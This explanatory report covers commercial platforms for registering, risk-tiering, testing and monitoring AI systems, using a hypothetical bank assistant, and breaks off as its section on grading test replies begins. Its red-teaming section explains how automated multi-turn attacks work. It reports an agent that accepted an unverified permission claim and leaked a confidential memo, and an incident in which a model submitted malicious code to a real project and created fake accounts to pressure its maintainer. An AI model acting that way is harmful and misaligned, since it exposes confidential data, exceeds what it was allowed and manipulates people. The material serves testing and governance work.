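# Commercial platforms for testing, monitoring and governing AI models: what they do and whether they work

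## What the platforms are, who sells them and who buys them

Platforms for testing, monitoring and governing AI are commercial software that organisations use to list their AI systems, test them before release, watch them in use, block harmful outputs and keep the records that auditors and regulators ask for. A product counts as a platform if it combines several of these functions. A governance platform centres on the list of systems, risk assessment, approvals and compliance records. The buyers are deployers, meaning organisations that put an AI system to use, whether or not they built its model.

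The problem starts with record-keeping. A large company may run a credit-scoring model built by its own statisticians, a chatbot based on one supplier's language model, a coding assistant from another supplier, and dozens of business applications whose makers added AI features after the company bought them. Each team tests its system in its own way, or not at all, and keeps the results in its own files. If a regulator asks which systems handle customer data and who approved them, the company has no single record to consult.

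Staff also use AI tools that the organisation never approved, which the trade calls shadow AI. Holistic AI writes that most enterprises do not know what AI they are running. Business teams build their own agents (AI programs that take actions as well as writing text), suppliers embed AI without telling the procurement department, and engineers release models faster than anyone can update a manual list. Holistic AI sells governance software to fix this problem, so its statement about most enterprises is a sales claim. *How shadow AI and hidden subprocessors are challenging governance and compliance efforts* (LaCasse) reports that DataGrail reviewed the data protection assessments of 2,400 business software providers that advertise AI features. It found that 63.6% of them did not properly disclose the AI that their subcontractors used. DataGrail sells privacy software and so has an interest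 too, but its figure is firmer because it states what it counted.

### One system from proposal to production

A hypothetical bank wants an assistant on its website to answer customers' questions about cards, fees and accounts. Products on sale support each step in this example. The assistant will run on an outside supplier's language model, look up answers in the bank's product documents and block a card if a customer reports it lost.

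A product manager first enters the proposal in the registry, the central list of the bank's AI systems. *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026), a paper on compliance tools, examined ten commercial platforms and found that their registries commonly hold the system's name, purpose, owner, assignee, model details, data sources and deployment status. Lead time, the time from proposing a system to its use in production, starts with this entry.

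An entry that names only the model would miss most of what can go wrong here. Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), a guide for chief information officers, recommends governing the whole business system, including its prompts, retrieval sources, tools, suppliers and downstream actions. The bank's entry should include the power to block a card, because blocking one by mistake leaves a customer unable to pay.

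The bank then assigns the assistant a risk tier, which determines the reviews and tests it must pass. Platforms typically base the tier on the type of data, the model's provider, technical characteristics and the setting in which people will use the system. The assistant serves the public and handles account data, so it gets a higher tier than a tool that tidies up internal meeting notes. Each tier has a set of controls, which are specific safeguards or procedures that a law, a standard or company policy requires. One control for the assistant might be that it never discusses a balance before the customer has logged in.

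The engineers test the model by asking it questions with known answers and comparing its replies with those answers. To find failures they did not think of, they use automated red teaming, which is software that generates hostile or awkward inputs, such as a message in which a customer claims to work for the bank and asks for somebody else's balance. This can produce thousands of replies, more than anyone will read, so the bank scores them with a model grader, a language model that judges another model's outputs. The grader also makes mistakes, so somebody has to check a sample of its scores by hand.

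The results go to the people whose approval the tier requires, perhaps a compliance officer and the head of information security. They approve the release, refuse it or attach conditions, and the platform stores their decision with the test results. Their approval covers one particular combination of model, instructions, documents and permissions, so a registry entry that still reads "approved" is out of date if the engineers later switch to a newer model. The assistant's purpose stays the same after such a switch, but according to Frontier its quality, cost, hosting region and contractual exposure may all change.

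Once customers are using the assistant, a guardrail checks inputs, outputs or actions in real time and can block them. The monitoring software stores a trace of each request: the prompt, the retrieved data, any tool calls, the output and the timing. Staff use the traces to investigate complaints and to look for drift, which is a change in a system's inputs or behaviour compared with a reference period. Drift can happen even if the model stays the same. For example, if the bank changes its overdraft fees in March, customers will start asking questions that the January tests didn't cover.

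Three measures describe how well a guardrail or any other detector works, and vendors do not always report all three. Suppose that in one week the assistant sends 10,000 replies, of which 100 contain wrong advice about fees. The guardrail flags 270 replies, and 90 of those contain wrong advice.

- Recall, the share of real failures caught, is 90 out of 100, or 90%.
- The false positive rate, the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged, is 180 out of 9,900, or about 1.8%.
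- Precision, the share of flags that are right, is 90 out of 270, or one in three.

A vendor could truthfully advertise that its tool catches 90% of wrong replies and flags 1.8% of harmless ones. But about two out of three flags the bank's reviewers checked would be false alarms, because harmless replies outnumber wrong ones by 99 to one.

Some months later an auditor asks which version of the assistant was live on a given day, what tests it had passed and who had approved it. The bank can answer in an afternoon if the registry, test results, approval and traces all refer to the same version, but if they are in four products that don't share identifiers, someone has to piece together the answer from emails.

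### The product families

Several kinds of vendor sell parts of this process, and the bank could easily end up with three or four of them.

- Governance platforms hold the registry, the risk assessment, the approvals and the compliance records. Credo AI, Holistic AI and IBM's watsonx.governance belong here.
- Testing tools help engineers compare versions of a system and score the outputs. Whiting (2026), in *The 10 Coolest AI Observability And Governance Tools Of 2026 (So Far)*, a selection for the trade magazine CRN, includes Braintrust and an evaluation product from Comet.
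- Monitoring tools collect traces and raise alerts. Arize AX follows the steps of an agent's work, the tools it calls and the points where delays or errors occur. LogicMonitor's Envision began as monitoring software for ordinary IT systems and has added AI.
- Guardrail products sit in the path of the traffic and can stop it. Amazon sells Bedrock Guardrails; Galileo, now part of Cisco, combines guardrails with evaluation and monitoring.
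- General compliance software with an AI module comes from vendors whose customers already use it for privacy, security or audit work. Vanta covers more than 35 frameworks, most of them older than the current interest in AI. OneTrust scans websites and applications for privacy and regulatory risks and now offers an AI registry as well.

The families overlap a good deal. Arize AX tests systems during development and monitors them afterwards, and OneTrust competes directly with the specialist governance platforms. IAPP, the professional association for privacy staff, also sorts the vendors into groups in its *AI Governance Vendor Report*, but it worked mainly from public information and expects to expand or refine the groups. New labels also keep appearing. In November 2026, Livingston and Ashoori (2026) announced IBM's place in a new ranking of "AI agent management platforms" in *IBM named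 a Leader in the 2026 Gartner® Magic Quadrant™*, five months after IBM had appeared in a ranking of AI governance platforms.

Different people in an organisation buy different kinds of product. Credo AI's *AI Governance finally has a Magic Quadrant* assigns governance to chief AI and data officers and to risk and compliance staff, who answer to the board, regulators and auditors. It assigns AI security, which includes defence against attacks and inspection of live traffic, to security engineers. Testing and monitoring tools sell mostly to the engineering and product teams that build the systems. Credo AI benefits from a separate governance budget, but this division of labour does exist. As a result, the compliance officer who writes the rule about balances may have no access to the product that could enforce it. This gap is Frontier's main complaint about the market. One product may list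 AI across the whole company but control only some of it, while another may reliably block a tool call but keep no record of the business rule behind the block.

Whether a company needs a specialist platform is debatable. Gartner, the largest name in technology research for corporate buyers, says in *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) that traditional governance, risk and compliance software cannot handle real-time automated decisions, bias or misuse, and it cites its own survey of 360 organisations in support. Ashoori and Byrd (2026), in *IBM is a Leader in the Gartner® AI Governance Platforms Magic Quadrant™*, describe IBM's watsonx.governance as a combination of AI governance and general compliance software. Gartner also expects large enterprises to run an average of ten governance, risk and compliance products by 2028, up from eight in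 2025. A bank that already owns eight has good reason to ask whether one of them could take on the registry. Gartner itself suggests considering existing business intelligence software for monitoring AI risks before buying something new.

### Four common components

Yang and colleagues offer the clearest account of what the products have in common. They analysed ten prominent platforms and concluded that, for all their differences in emphasis, the products converge on four components:

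1. a registry of AI systems and uses;
2. risk assessment, often inside the registry entry;
3. automated testing of models for fairness, robustness, accuracy or the safety of responses to prompts, in some products with guardrails;
4. assessment of compliance with particular laws and standards, usually through questionnaires or templates.

The products have less in common than the list suggests. In Yang and colleagues' comparison of ten products, all ten have a registry and nine have risk assessment, but only eight offer model testing and seven offer compliance assessment. Only five have all four features: Collibra, OneTrust, VerifyWise, LumeNova and OpenLayer. Credo AI and Vanta are listed without model testing, Atlan and IBM without compliance assessment, and Amazon Bedrock without risk or compliance assessment.

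The comparison credits a product only with features that its vendor explicitly offers, so a blank may only mean that the marketing material lacks detail. IBM's product receives a blank even though IBM mentions regulatory obligations and compliance workflows in its own description. Yang and colleagues had a reason to look for gaps in the commercial products, especially in compliance assessment, because they were presenting their own research tool for checking a system against several laws at once. They also object to the cost of these products, whose published prices run from about $800 a month to six figures a year.

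The four do not include monitoring in use as a separate item. Some of the products do monitor models in use, but a bank that bought a platform for its registry and questionnaires could still need another product to store traces and detect drift.

### The size of the market

Gartner puts spending on AI governance platforms at $492 million in 2026 and expects it to pass $1 billion by 2030. The market is small compared with all AI spending, which Gartner estimates at $2.7 trillion in 2026 (Kitson, 2026, *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026*). About 18 cents of every $1,000 spent on AI goes to governance platforms, though the comparison is rough because much of the total pays for data centres and chips.

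In *AI Governance Software Spend Will See 30% CAGR From 2024 To 2030*, Gartner's competitor Forrester forecasts that spending on off-the-shelf AI governance software will reach $15.8 billion in 2030, roughly fifteen times the level that Gartner expects the market to pass. Different views of demand can hardly explain so wide a gap. The two firms are almost certainly counting different products, so anyone who quotes either figure should say what it covers.

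Even a single firm changes its categories. In August 2026 Gartner (2026) placed governance platforms in a larger market for "securing AI", alongside application security, usage control and gateways, and forecast almost $4.8 billion for that market in 2027. It named application security as the largest of the four segments, at about $851 million. Four segments no larger than that would total at most $3.4 billion, well short of the forecast, so the split is too unreliable to use for budgeting, though the direction of the forecast is plausible. Gartner's view of the competition is more useful to a buyer. It expects large vendors to keep their lead in governance platforms by adding AI features to software that their customers already own.

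### Gartner's first ranking

In June 2026 Gartner published its first Magic Quadrant for AI governance platforms, a chart that sorts vendors into four groups by their ability to execute and completeness of vision. The placements below come from OneTrust's published description of the chart, and the meanings of the groups are paraphrased from Gartner.

| Group | Meaning | Vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Execute well now and are well placed for the future | IBM, ServiceNow, Truyo |
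| Challengers | Execute well now but do not show that they understand where the market is going | Holistic AI |
| Visionaries | Understand where the market is going, or want to change its rules, but do not yet execute well | Airia, Credo AI, ModelOp, Monitaur, OneTrust |
| Niche players | Do well in a small segment, or lack focus and do not outperform others | Cranium AI, Relyance AI, Saidot, SAP |

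Gartner lists thirteen vendors but counted more than 100 that market AI governance capabilities, and Frontier's directory has 46 entries. Only three of the ten platforms that Yang and colleagues chose as prominent (Credo AI, IBM and OneTrust) also appear in Gartner's list. A vendor may be missing because its product belongs to another family or falls outside the entry criteria, so its absence is weak evidence about the product's quality. Entry criteria can also favour vendors that are already well known. According to Spotlight AR, Forrester's conditions for entry to its own ranking include frequent mention by Forrester's clients.

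A companion report, Gartner's *Critical Capabilities for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), assesses the products more directly. It scores the same vendors on 13 capabilities, including discovery and registry, evidence collection, workflow and approvals, audit trail, policy enforcement and ease of implementation. It then combines the scores for four uses: risk and compliance, security, governance operations, and the governance of agents. Holistic AI came first for risk and compliance, with 3.90 out of 5, although the chart did not place it among the Leaders.

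The 13 headings do not include model testing, which Yang and colleagues found in eight of their ten platforms, or the accuracy of detection. A bank could read both reports and still not know how many wrong answers about overdraft fees a given product would catch, or whether the vendor's customers have fewer incidents than other companies. Gartner describes its publications as opinions, not statements of fact. It recommends a Magic Quadrant as "a first step" and adds that a niche player may suit some buyers better than a market leader. In a passage that Holistic AI quotes on its website, Gartner also writes that "few products meet the comprehensive needs of enterprise-level AI governance leaders".

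Vendors make stronger claims in their marketing. OneTrust says that Gartner cited its "execution and vision", although Gartner ranked it as a Visionary, which it defines as a vendor that does not yet execute well. Holistic AI advertises that it is the only Challenger, and treats the evaluations as a sign that its platform works in production for customers.

### How analyst firms earn their money

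Gartner sells to both sides of the market it rates. Its *2025 Annual Report* gives revenue of $6.5 billion for the year, including $5.1 billion from research and advice, $645 million from conferences and $552 million from consulting. Most of the money comes from organisations that use technology. But Gartner's *2024 Annual Report* attributes a little under a quarter of the firm's $5.3 billion in subscription contracts to technology vendors, which is more than $1 billion. Vendors subscribe to the research, pay for advice on strategy and, as Gartner's *Independence and Objectivity* acknowledges, rent exhibition space at its conferences.

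This invites the suspicion that vendors can pay for a better place. Gartner (2025) denies this, stating that client status never affects inclusion or outcome and that its analysts may not advise vendors on how to improve their position. People who have worked there largely agree. CloudPundit's *Vendors, Magic Quadrants, and client status* (2012), a blog post by a Gartner analyst, warned that analysts would probably laugh at vendors who tried to use their spending as leverage. Rich (2013), who had left the firm more than six years earlier, insisted in *The Gartner Tax and Magic Quadrants* that vendors cannot directly buy a rating, but allowed that money can influence the process.

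NetScout, a maker of network software, sued Gartner over a 2014 report, alleging that Gartner gave higher ratings to vendors who bought its consulting services. According to Penn in *Tort Law Supreme Court Opinion*, the trial court found no evidence of such a scheme, because NetScout's own expert could not conclude that ratings rose with the amount a vendor spent. The Connecticut Supreme Court upheld the judgment on a different ground, that Gartner's statements about NetScout were opinions, for which NetScout could not sue. The ruling protects the ratings legally but does not establish that they are accurate.

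It thus looks unlikely that vendors pay Gartner directly for their position, though most of the evidence is old and comes from Gartner or people who worked there. Two milder influences are easier to see. Buyers who aren't Gartner clients often get the report from a vendor. OneTrust, Credo AI, Holistic AI and IBM all offer copies, and vendors have little reason to circulate a report in which they did badly. Gartner also gains when a new category of software becomes established, because buyers then want advice on it and vendors want to be seen in it. The Gartner release with the $492 million forecast calls governance platforms "essential" and ends with the dates of the company's next conferences.

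## Listing AI systems and assigning risk levels

All ten products that Yang and colleagues compared have a registry, so a buyer learns little from seeing one on a vendor's feature list. The buyer has to fill the registry, and each source of information covers only part of the AI in use.

### How the entries get in

| Route | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Forms that staff fill in | Planned systems, with their purpose and owner | Anything staff do not recognise as AI or do not think they must declare |
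| Connectors to cloud accounts and model services | Models, access keys and permissions in linked accounts | Accounts that nobody linked; the business purpose |
| Sign-on logs | Outside services that staff enter with a company login | Personal accounts and separate passwords |
| Network, device and browser records | Visits to known AI websites and apps | Unknown apps, private devices, AI inside approved software |
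| Invoices, card payments and contracts | Paid tools, including some that the IT department never saw | Free tools; AI that the contract does not mention |

Forms are the main way to record a system before it is built. Yang and colleagues point out that products that scan code or system records only work once there is something to scan. But a form depends on what the person filling it in knows. The best independent evidence of this is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the US tax agency, the IRS, by the audit office of the US Congress. IRS officials did not know that ID.me, a contractor that verifies taxpayers' identities, was using AI, so they had not listed it. The agency's criminal investigators had left out several contracted tools that gather online information for building cases, partly because they found the rules on commercial tools unclear.

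Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues (2026), in *AI Trust OS*, describe how older compliance products such as Vanta use connectors, which are links to other systems' records, to collect settings from cloud accounts, code stores and login systems on a schedule. This works well for systems that somebody has already declared. To find the others, Bandara and colleagues propose reading the traces that engineers already collect for debugging. A trace shows which program called which model, so the platform can add an entry for any program it has not seen before. They expect this to give a fuller list than any manual registry. However, it only works where engineers have installed tracing, and informal experiments that nobody approved are the least likely to have it.

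Network discovery has a similar weakness. According to Microsoft's *Find your cloud app and calculate risk scores*, the company's product compares traffic logs with a catalogue of more than 31,000 cloud apps and by default cannot discover apps outside it. Microsoft also uses records from software on each device to extend the search to laptops outside the office network. Browser controls depend on the browser, so Microsoft advises customers to set their rules in Edge and block other browsers. The results still need checking. In a help-forum post, *Defender for Cloud Apps Generative AI Category*, a customer reported that the product had found more than 100 apps but no generative AI, even though the customer had opened ChatGPT and Gemini to test it. This is one person's experience, and an unusual set-up may explain it, but any buyer can repeat the test in ten minutes.

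Payment records sometimes reveal AI use that technical methods miss. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) cites a company whose staff had charged $120,000 a year of AI spending to their own cards. None of that spending appeared on any AI supplier's dashboard. Contracts are harder to search. IRS purchasing staff told GAO that contracts tend to describe the result the agency wants and may never mention AI, though an official who had tried keyword searches thought they were feasible.

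A second way of finding AI systems also makes it easy to check how complete the first is. If a bank's payment records show 50 AI subscriptions and its registry contains 30 of them, the registry's recall for paid tools is 60%.

### Agents and features inside other software

Suppose the bank's sales team builds an agent inside the customer-management software the bank has used for years. The agent runs on the supplier's servers, so the network log shows only ordinary traffic to an approved product. The sign-on log shows ordinary logins, and the invoice may not change. Often the only record is in the product's administration pages, so the platform needs a connector for that product. The same is true of an AI feature that a supplier switches on in a routine update. The bank's contracts can require suppliers to announce such features, but announcements alone may be unreliable, since DataGrail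 found that most of the suppliers it reviewed did not properly disclose their subcontractors' AI.

An agent also needs a more detailed inventory entry than a chatbot. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording who owns the agent, who approved it, where it runs, which systems it can reach and which credentials it holds. In the survey behind that advice, 21% of organisations kept a real-time registry of their agents, 32% had records that were not real-time, another 32% planned to build a registry within a year, and 8% had none. Many kept more than one list, with 60% using a custom or standalone database, 42% their login system and 34% an internal service registry. Strata, which sells identity software for agents, commissioned the survey.

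Executives' confidence is a poor guide to whether the list is complete. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, 68% of respondents reported high confidence in their visibility into their agents, while 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. If the same people answered both questions, at least half reported both. Some may have been confident because their tools had found the unknown agents, but until then those agents had been running without a recorded owner.

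### How many organisations have a complete inventory

The claim that fewer than one in five organisations have a complete AI inventory comes from *AI in motion* (IBM Institute for Business Value, 2026), a survey of 1,006 senior executives between late 2025 and early 2026. It puts the share at 18%, and finds that 27% know where their AI is in use. The published text calls the inventory "complete" in one place and "current" in another, but a list can include every system and still be out of date. The answers are executives' opinions of their own organisations, and IBM sells software to address this problem. The figure is reasonable evidence that most large organisations admit to gaps, but it does not measure how large those gaps are.

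EY (2026) also concluded from its survey of senior AI executives that controls were not keeping pace with deployment. That survey, the *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026), found that of 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion, 98% reported having a formal AI policy, but 26% said they could not detect unauthorised agents in their own systems.

Data from real networks would be better than opinions, and *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a count of this kind by the security vendor Reco. *Shadow AI is already inside your company* (Adebayo, 2026) adds that small companies in Reco's data averaged 414 unapproved AI tools per 1,000 employees, which is only about 21 tools at a firm of 50 people. Reco's figures cover only what its own product observed. Adebayo's article also repeats an IBM estimate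 that shadow AI adds $670,000 to the cost of a breach.

A US Government Accountability Office (GAO) review of federal agencies' 2022 AI inventories found comprehensive information at five agencies and incomplete or inaccurate data at the other 15. Two inventories included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI. Under US guidance, agencies had to list every regression model in 2023 but not in 2024, so a shorter list could mean better governance, less AI or just a changed definition.

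### From answers to a risk tier

Assigning risk levels starts with deciding what to assess. Under the approach of Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, institutions assess each use of AI separately, according to Hogan Lovells. One language model that answers customers and also summarises meeting notes therefore needs two assessments. The regulator proposed that institutions keep a complete, up-to-date inventory that includes outside suppliers' AI, and assess each use by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it, according to Waystone (2026). According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the final guidelines date from October 2026, the oversight and risk management requirements take effect in October 2027, and the life-cycle controls take effect in October 2028.

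For the bank's website assistant, the questions might be:

- Whom could an error hurt, and how badly? A wrongly blocked card leaves a customer unable to pay.
- What data does the assistant use? It handles account data.
- What can it do without a person's approval? It can block a card.
- Can staff reverse a mistake? They can unblock the card, but the customer may already have missed a payment.
- How much of the system can the bank inspect? Very little, because the model belongs to a supplier.

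Rules then turn the answers into a tier. The simplest kind sorts systems by what they can do:

| Tier | Systems in it | Reviews before release |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Internal tools with no customer data and no power to act | The owner confirms the entry; compliance staff check a sample |
| Medium | Systems that use customer data or write to customers | Standard tests and a privacy review |
| High | Systems that act on accounts or influence credit decisions | The medium-tier reviews, red teaming, a security review and sign-off by compliance and information security |

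A system goes into the highest tier whose description it meets. The assistant is high-tier because it can block cards, and it would drop to medium if the engineers removed that ability. Legal risk categories, such as those in the EU's AI Act, need a separate check because they may not match the company's own tiers.

Other schemes add up points. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* weights every question and produces two totals, a raw impact score for the risks and a mitigation score for how the department manages them. An earlier edition, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, had 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation. In one completed form from the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a system for managing a claims workload scored 30 for raw impact and 29 for mitigation. The safeguards did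 not lower the final score, which stayed at 30 and put the system in Level 1, which requires no peer review and no notice.

The boundaries between levels matter a great deal to project teams. An early draft of the Canadian rules, the Government of Canada's *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, required no approval at Level I but sent projects at Levels II to IV to an architecture review board. A team just above the line could avoid the board by answering one question more favourably. A points-based score suits an organisation that must compare hundreds of different systems, but a rule such as "anything that can block a card is high-tier" is harder to dispute and easier to audit.

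A tier is only valid for the system that staff assessed. The IRS requires owners to check their entries at least once a year and to update them when a system's purpose, status, risks or benefits change. The bank should also reassess the assistant whenever one of these happens:

- the engineers change the model, its instructions or its sources of data;
- the assistant gains a tool or a permission;
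- another department or a new group of customers starts using it;
- the supplier changes its terms or where it processes data;
- an incident or a new law shows that the old answers were wrong or incomplete.

The third event, a new use for an existing system, is easy to miss because nothing technical changes. The IRS built one system to help select tax returns for research audits. Two other business units now use it to select audits for suspected non-compliance, where an error can affect a taxpayer directly. All three uses shared one inventory entry. GAO thought they needed separate entries so that staff could weigh the risks of each. IRS officials disagreed because the uses had similar goals. GAO had the better argument, since a risk level reflects how a system's errors affect people, and the new uses changed those effects.

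### What a dashboard score contains

A risk dashboard usually shows the number of systems in each tier, overdue reviews, open problems and a score for each system or supplier. Anyone who relies on the score needs to know how the vendor calculates it.

Microsoft publishes its method for scoring the risk of cloud apps, including AI apps. It marks each property of an app from 0 to 10, with yes-or-no properties such as support for multifactor login getting either 10 or 0. It combines the marks into four category scores (general, security, compliance and legal) and averages those, weighting them equally unless the customer changes the weights. If the security category had 20 equally weighted properties, an app that failed on encryption and was perfect everywhere else would get 9.5 for security and about 9.9 overall.

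The general category includes the supplier's founding year and the app's popularity. These details help in judging whether a supplier is established, but they don't cover what the bank's staff do with the app.

Scores from different vendors are hard to combine. A high score is good in Microsoft's system but bad in Skyhigh Security's *Risk Attributes*, where a service that does not offer file sharing gets 10 and one whose position is not publicly known gets 50. The two also treat missing information differently. Microsoft lets customers choose whether missing values count against an app, and an app with unknown properties may have no score at all. The University of Maryland, Baltimore, which uses Microsoft's scores, warns staff that AI apps outside the catalogue will appear as unscored. A dashboard that leaves these apps out of its average can understate risk because it omits the apps the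 company knows least about.

An average can hide a serious failure even when every score is correct. Suppose the bank scores its assistant out of 100 on accuracy, security, fairness, documentation and protection of account data, and the results are 95, 95, 95, 95 and 20. The average is 80, so if the pass mark is 75, the assistant goes live even though it gives out other people's account details. Giving account data twice the weight of each other check would lower the average only to 70.

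The table compares the assistant with two other systems. System B scores 80 on everything. System C scores 95 on everything except documentation, where it gets 60.

| Rule | Assistant | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 75 | Pass (80) | Pass (80) | Pass (88) |
| Lowest score of at least 75 | Fail (20) | Pass (80) | Fail (60) |
| Separate minimums: 50 for documentation, 75 for the rest | Fail | Pass | Pass |

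The worst-case rule catches the assistant but also stops System C because of its paperwork. It also fails more sound systems as the number of checks grows. If each of 20 independent checks has a 5% chance of wrongly giving a sound system a low score, about 64% of sound systems will fail at least one, and people soon learn to ignore a dashboard that shows mostly failures.

Hard thresholds let the bank decide in advance which failures good scores elsewhere can't offset. With three such checks and the same error rate, about 14% of sound systems would wrongly fail, few enough for someone to review by hand. However, somebody must choose and defend each minimum, and a minimum of 75 would reject a system that scores 74, even though it is hardly worse than one that scores 75. Thresholds are still the best way to decide whether to release a system. An average is fine for deciding which passing systems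 should get attention first, as long as the dashboard also shows the lowest score.

### Stale entries, understated risk and duplicate records

GAO found at least one quality problem in 62 entries of the IRS inventory, which listed 126 active uses in June 2025. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly 10% had no status or stage of development. Some entries were added very late. The IRS began work on a system for spotting possible insider threats in November 2022 but did not list it until June 2025. After staff cuts in 2025, the agency suspended its quality reviews and accepted entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit. Officials preferred a partial entry to none, which is sensible, but entries this sparse don't contain enough information to assign a risk tier.

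Software can fix some of this by requiring every field to be filled in, sending reminders and marking entries as expired when their review dates pass. But people still have to talk to the owner to find out whether the answers are true.

Owners have reasons to understate risk, because the person answering the risk questions often wants to launch the system. According to Neely, 91% of the companies in EY's survey were piloting or deploying agents, and 47% of those admitted bypassing governance at least once to meet a deadline. AI use can also go unreported because of a misunderstanding. ExecutiveGov reports that officials at the US Small Business Administration believed between 2021 and 2023 that they had no AI to report, and that a senator later asked why, since the agency had publicly acknowledged using AI to detect fraud. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*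 dates the agency's first public inventory, which listed seven uses, to March 2026.

The bank can reduce the problem by taking facts directly from its systems where possible. For example, a connector can check whether the assistant has permission to block cards, so the bank doesn't have to ask the owner. Staff outside the project should check the remaining answers, including a sample from the low tier. The IRS brought back expert review in February 2026, but only for uses already labeled "high-impact", so reviewers may never see a use whose owner understated its risk. Outside staff should also check manual changes to scores. Microsoft's product lets administrators raise an app's score from 8 to 10 because their company encourages its use, and Microsoft recommends that they record the reason.

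Finding the same system through several routes creates duplicate records. The assistant might be registered as "Customer Helper" from a form, under a project code from the cloud account, and under the supplier's name from an invoice. These records inflate the count and may carry different risk tiers. Matching by name will not catch them, so the bank needs one identifier that engineers attach to the cloud project, the access key and the purchase order. Staff can also merge records that should stay separate. The IRS had put a code-translation tool and a chatbot that answers questions about code into one entry, although the two worked independently.

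Similar entries may also describe separate systems. GAO found at least six IRS systems for extracting data from paper tax forms, from different vendors and across five business units. It also found two that analysed the same tax form for possible audit issues. Officials responsible for one of those two said they might have avoided the time and expense of building it if they had known about the other sooner.

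## Testing a system before release

The bank's website assistant is in the high tier, so it needs standard tests and red teaming before customers can use it. Test runs follow much the same order in every product. Staff choose the failures to look for, then write or generate cases that might cause them. The software sends those cases to the system, grades the replies and compares the results with a release threshold. Engineers repeat the run after each change.

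### Choosing the failures

The table shows how the bank might test for five common kinds of failure.

| Failure | Test case for the assistant | How to grade it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | A question about overdraft fees that the product documents answer | Compare the figure in the reply with the document |
| Bias | The same question from two customers who differ only in name or age | Compare the two replies, then the results over many pairs |
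| Privacy leaks | A request for another customer's details | Search the reply for data planted in a test account |
| Harmful content | A message that invites abuse or reckless financial advice | Use a model grader, with a person checking a sample |
| Misuse of tools | A message that gives no good reason to block a card | Check the card system's records |

Testing for bias requires pairs of questions that differ only in a trait such as the customer's age, because a single reply rarely shows bias. If the assistant tells a 70-year-old to visit a branch, that may be good advice. The bias only becomes visible if 30-year-olds who ask the same question get an answer online.

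Testing products come with long lists of ready-made failure types. One such product is Promptfoo, which has an open-source version and whose purchase OpenAI (2026) announced in March. It has tests for leaks of personal data, unauthorised commitments and invented market data. Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM Agents* adds checks on whether an agent respects users' access rights and whether someone can trick it into using functions outside its job. The bank's staff still have to write a custom policy for their own rule that the assistant must not discuss a balance before login, because no ready-made list includes it.

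Software gives the least help with failures that nobody has thought of. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) sorted 390 tools for auditing AI and placed only 45 in the group that helps auditors discover harms. Its search ended in 2023, but the problem remains. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) did not count the chip maker NVIDIA's scanner as open-ended red teaming, because a scanner catalogues known weaknesses and finding new kinds takes qualified experts. The bank's best source of new failure types is probably its call-centre staff, who know what confuses customers and what fraudsters try.

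### How automated red teaming works

Staff can write ordinary questions from the product documents. Hostile cases take more imagination, and the bank needs many of them, so it uses software. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) describes a setup in which an adversarial model writes hostile messages to the target, which is the model under test, and a grader decides whether each one succeeded.

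Promptfoo's *Architecture* divides the writing of attacks between two kinds of module. A plugin writes messages aimed at one type of failure, such as a leak of personal data. A strategy changes how the message reaches the target, for example by disguising its wording or spreading the request over several turns. A run then goes like this:

1. An engineer describes the assistant's purpose, selects plugins and strategies, and connects Promptfoo to the assistant.
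2. Promptfoo generates the messages and sends them.
3. A grader examines each reply. If it finds a failure, that line of attack ends.
4. If not, Promptfoo writes a follow-up that takes account of the earlier attempts, and continues until it finds a failure or reaches a limit.
5. The final report lists each failure with its type, its severity, how the attack arrived and possible fixes.

Promptfoo's software requests the attacks from a cloud service, so the bank should find out which parts of the assistant's replies leave its network.

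Follow-up requests matter because an agent that refuses at first may comply later. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced a Promptfoo run against a workplace agent that could reach a confidential memo through a second agent. The workplace agent refused several requests from an ordinary employee, and would have passed a test that stopped at the first refusal. It then accepted an unverified claim of permission and posted the memo's figures in a group chat.

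NVIDIA's open-source scanner garak runs a library of prepared tests, called probes, on a model. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) counted 33 categories of probe, with detectors that check the replies by searching for keywords or using a trained model. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) describes a typical run, in which garak sent each model 35 probe variants, three times each, because a model can reply differently to the same message. Garak judged each reply automatically, which gave a success rate for each kind of attack. NVIDIA runs garak on its own models before release.

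Prepared probes make it easy to compare two versions of a system, since both receive the same messages. Generated attacks are better for testing the bank's own rules, because the adversarial model can read a description of the assistant and write messages about cards and fees. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes Promptfoo as usable from a configuration file, whereas users of PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source framework, have to know which attacks suit the target and how to combine them. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), written by Microsoft's own testers, credits PyRIT with a major shift from fully manual testing to testing supported by automation, with people still in charge.

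### Running the tests

The bank should test the complete assistant, including its instructions, documents, tools and permissions, because the approval will cover that combination. A language model that behaves well on its own may still block the wrong card once it has a tool for blocking cards.

The tests need a copy of the card system, filled with invented customers. Zhou and colleagues restored a saved copy of each application before every attempt, so that one attack could not affect the next. The copy also needs to be isolated from real systems. In July 2026, during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world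 harm resulted, and concludes that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves. The bank's test assistant should therefore have no password or network route that reaches the live card system.

### Grading the replies

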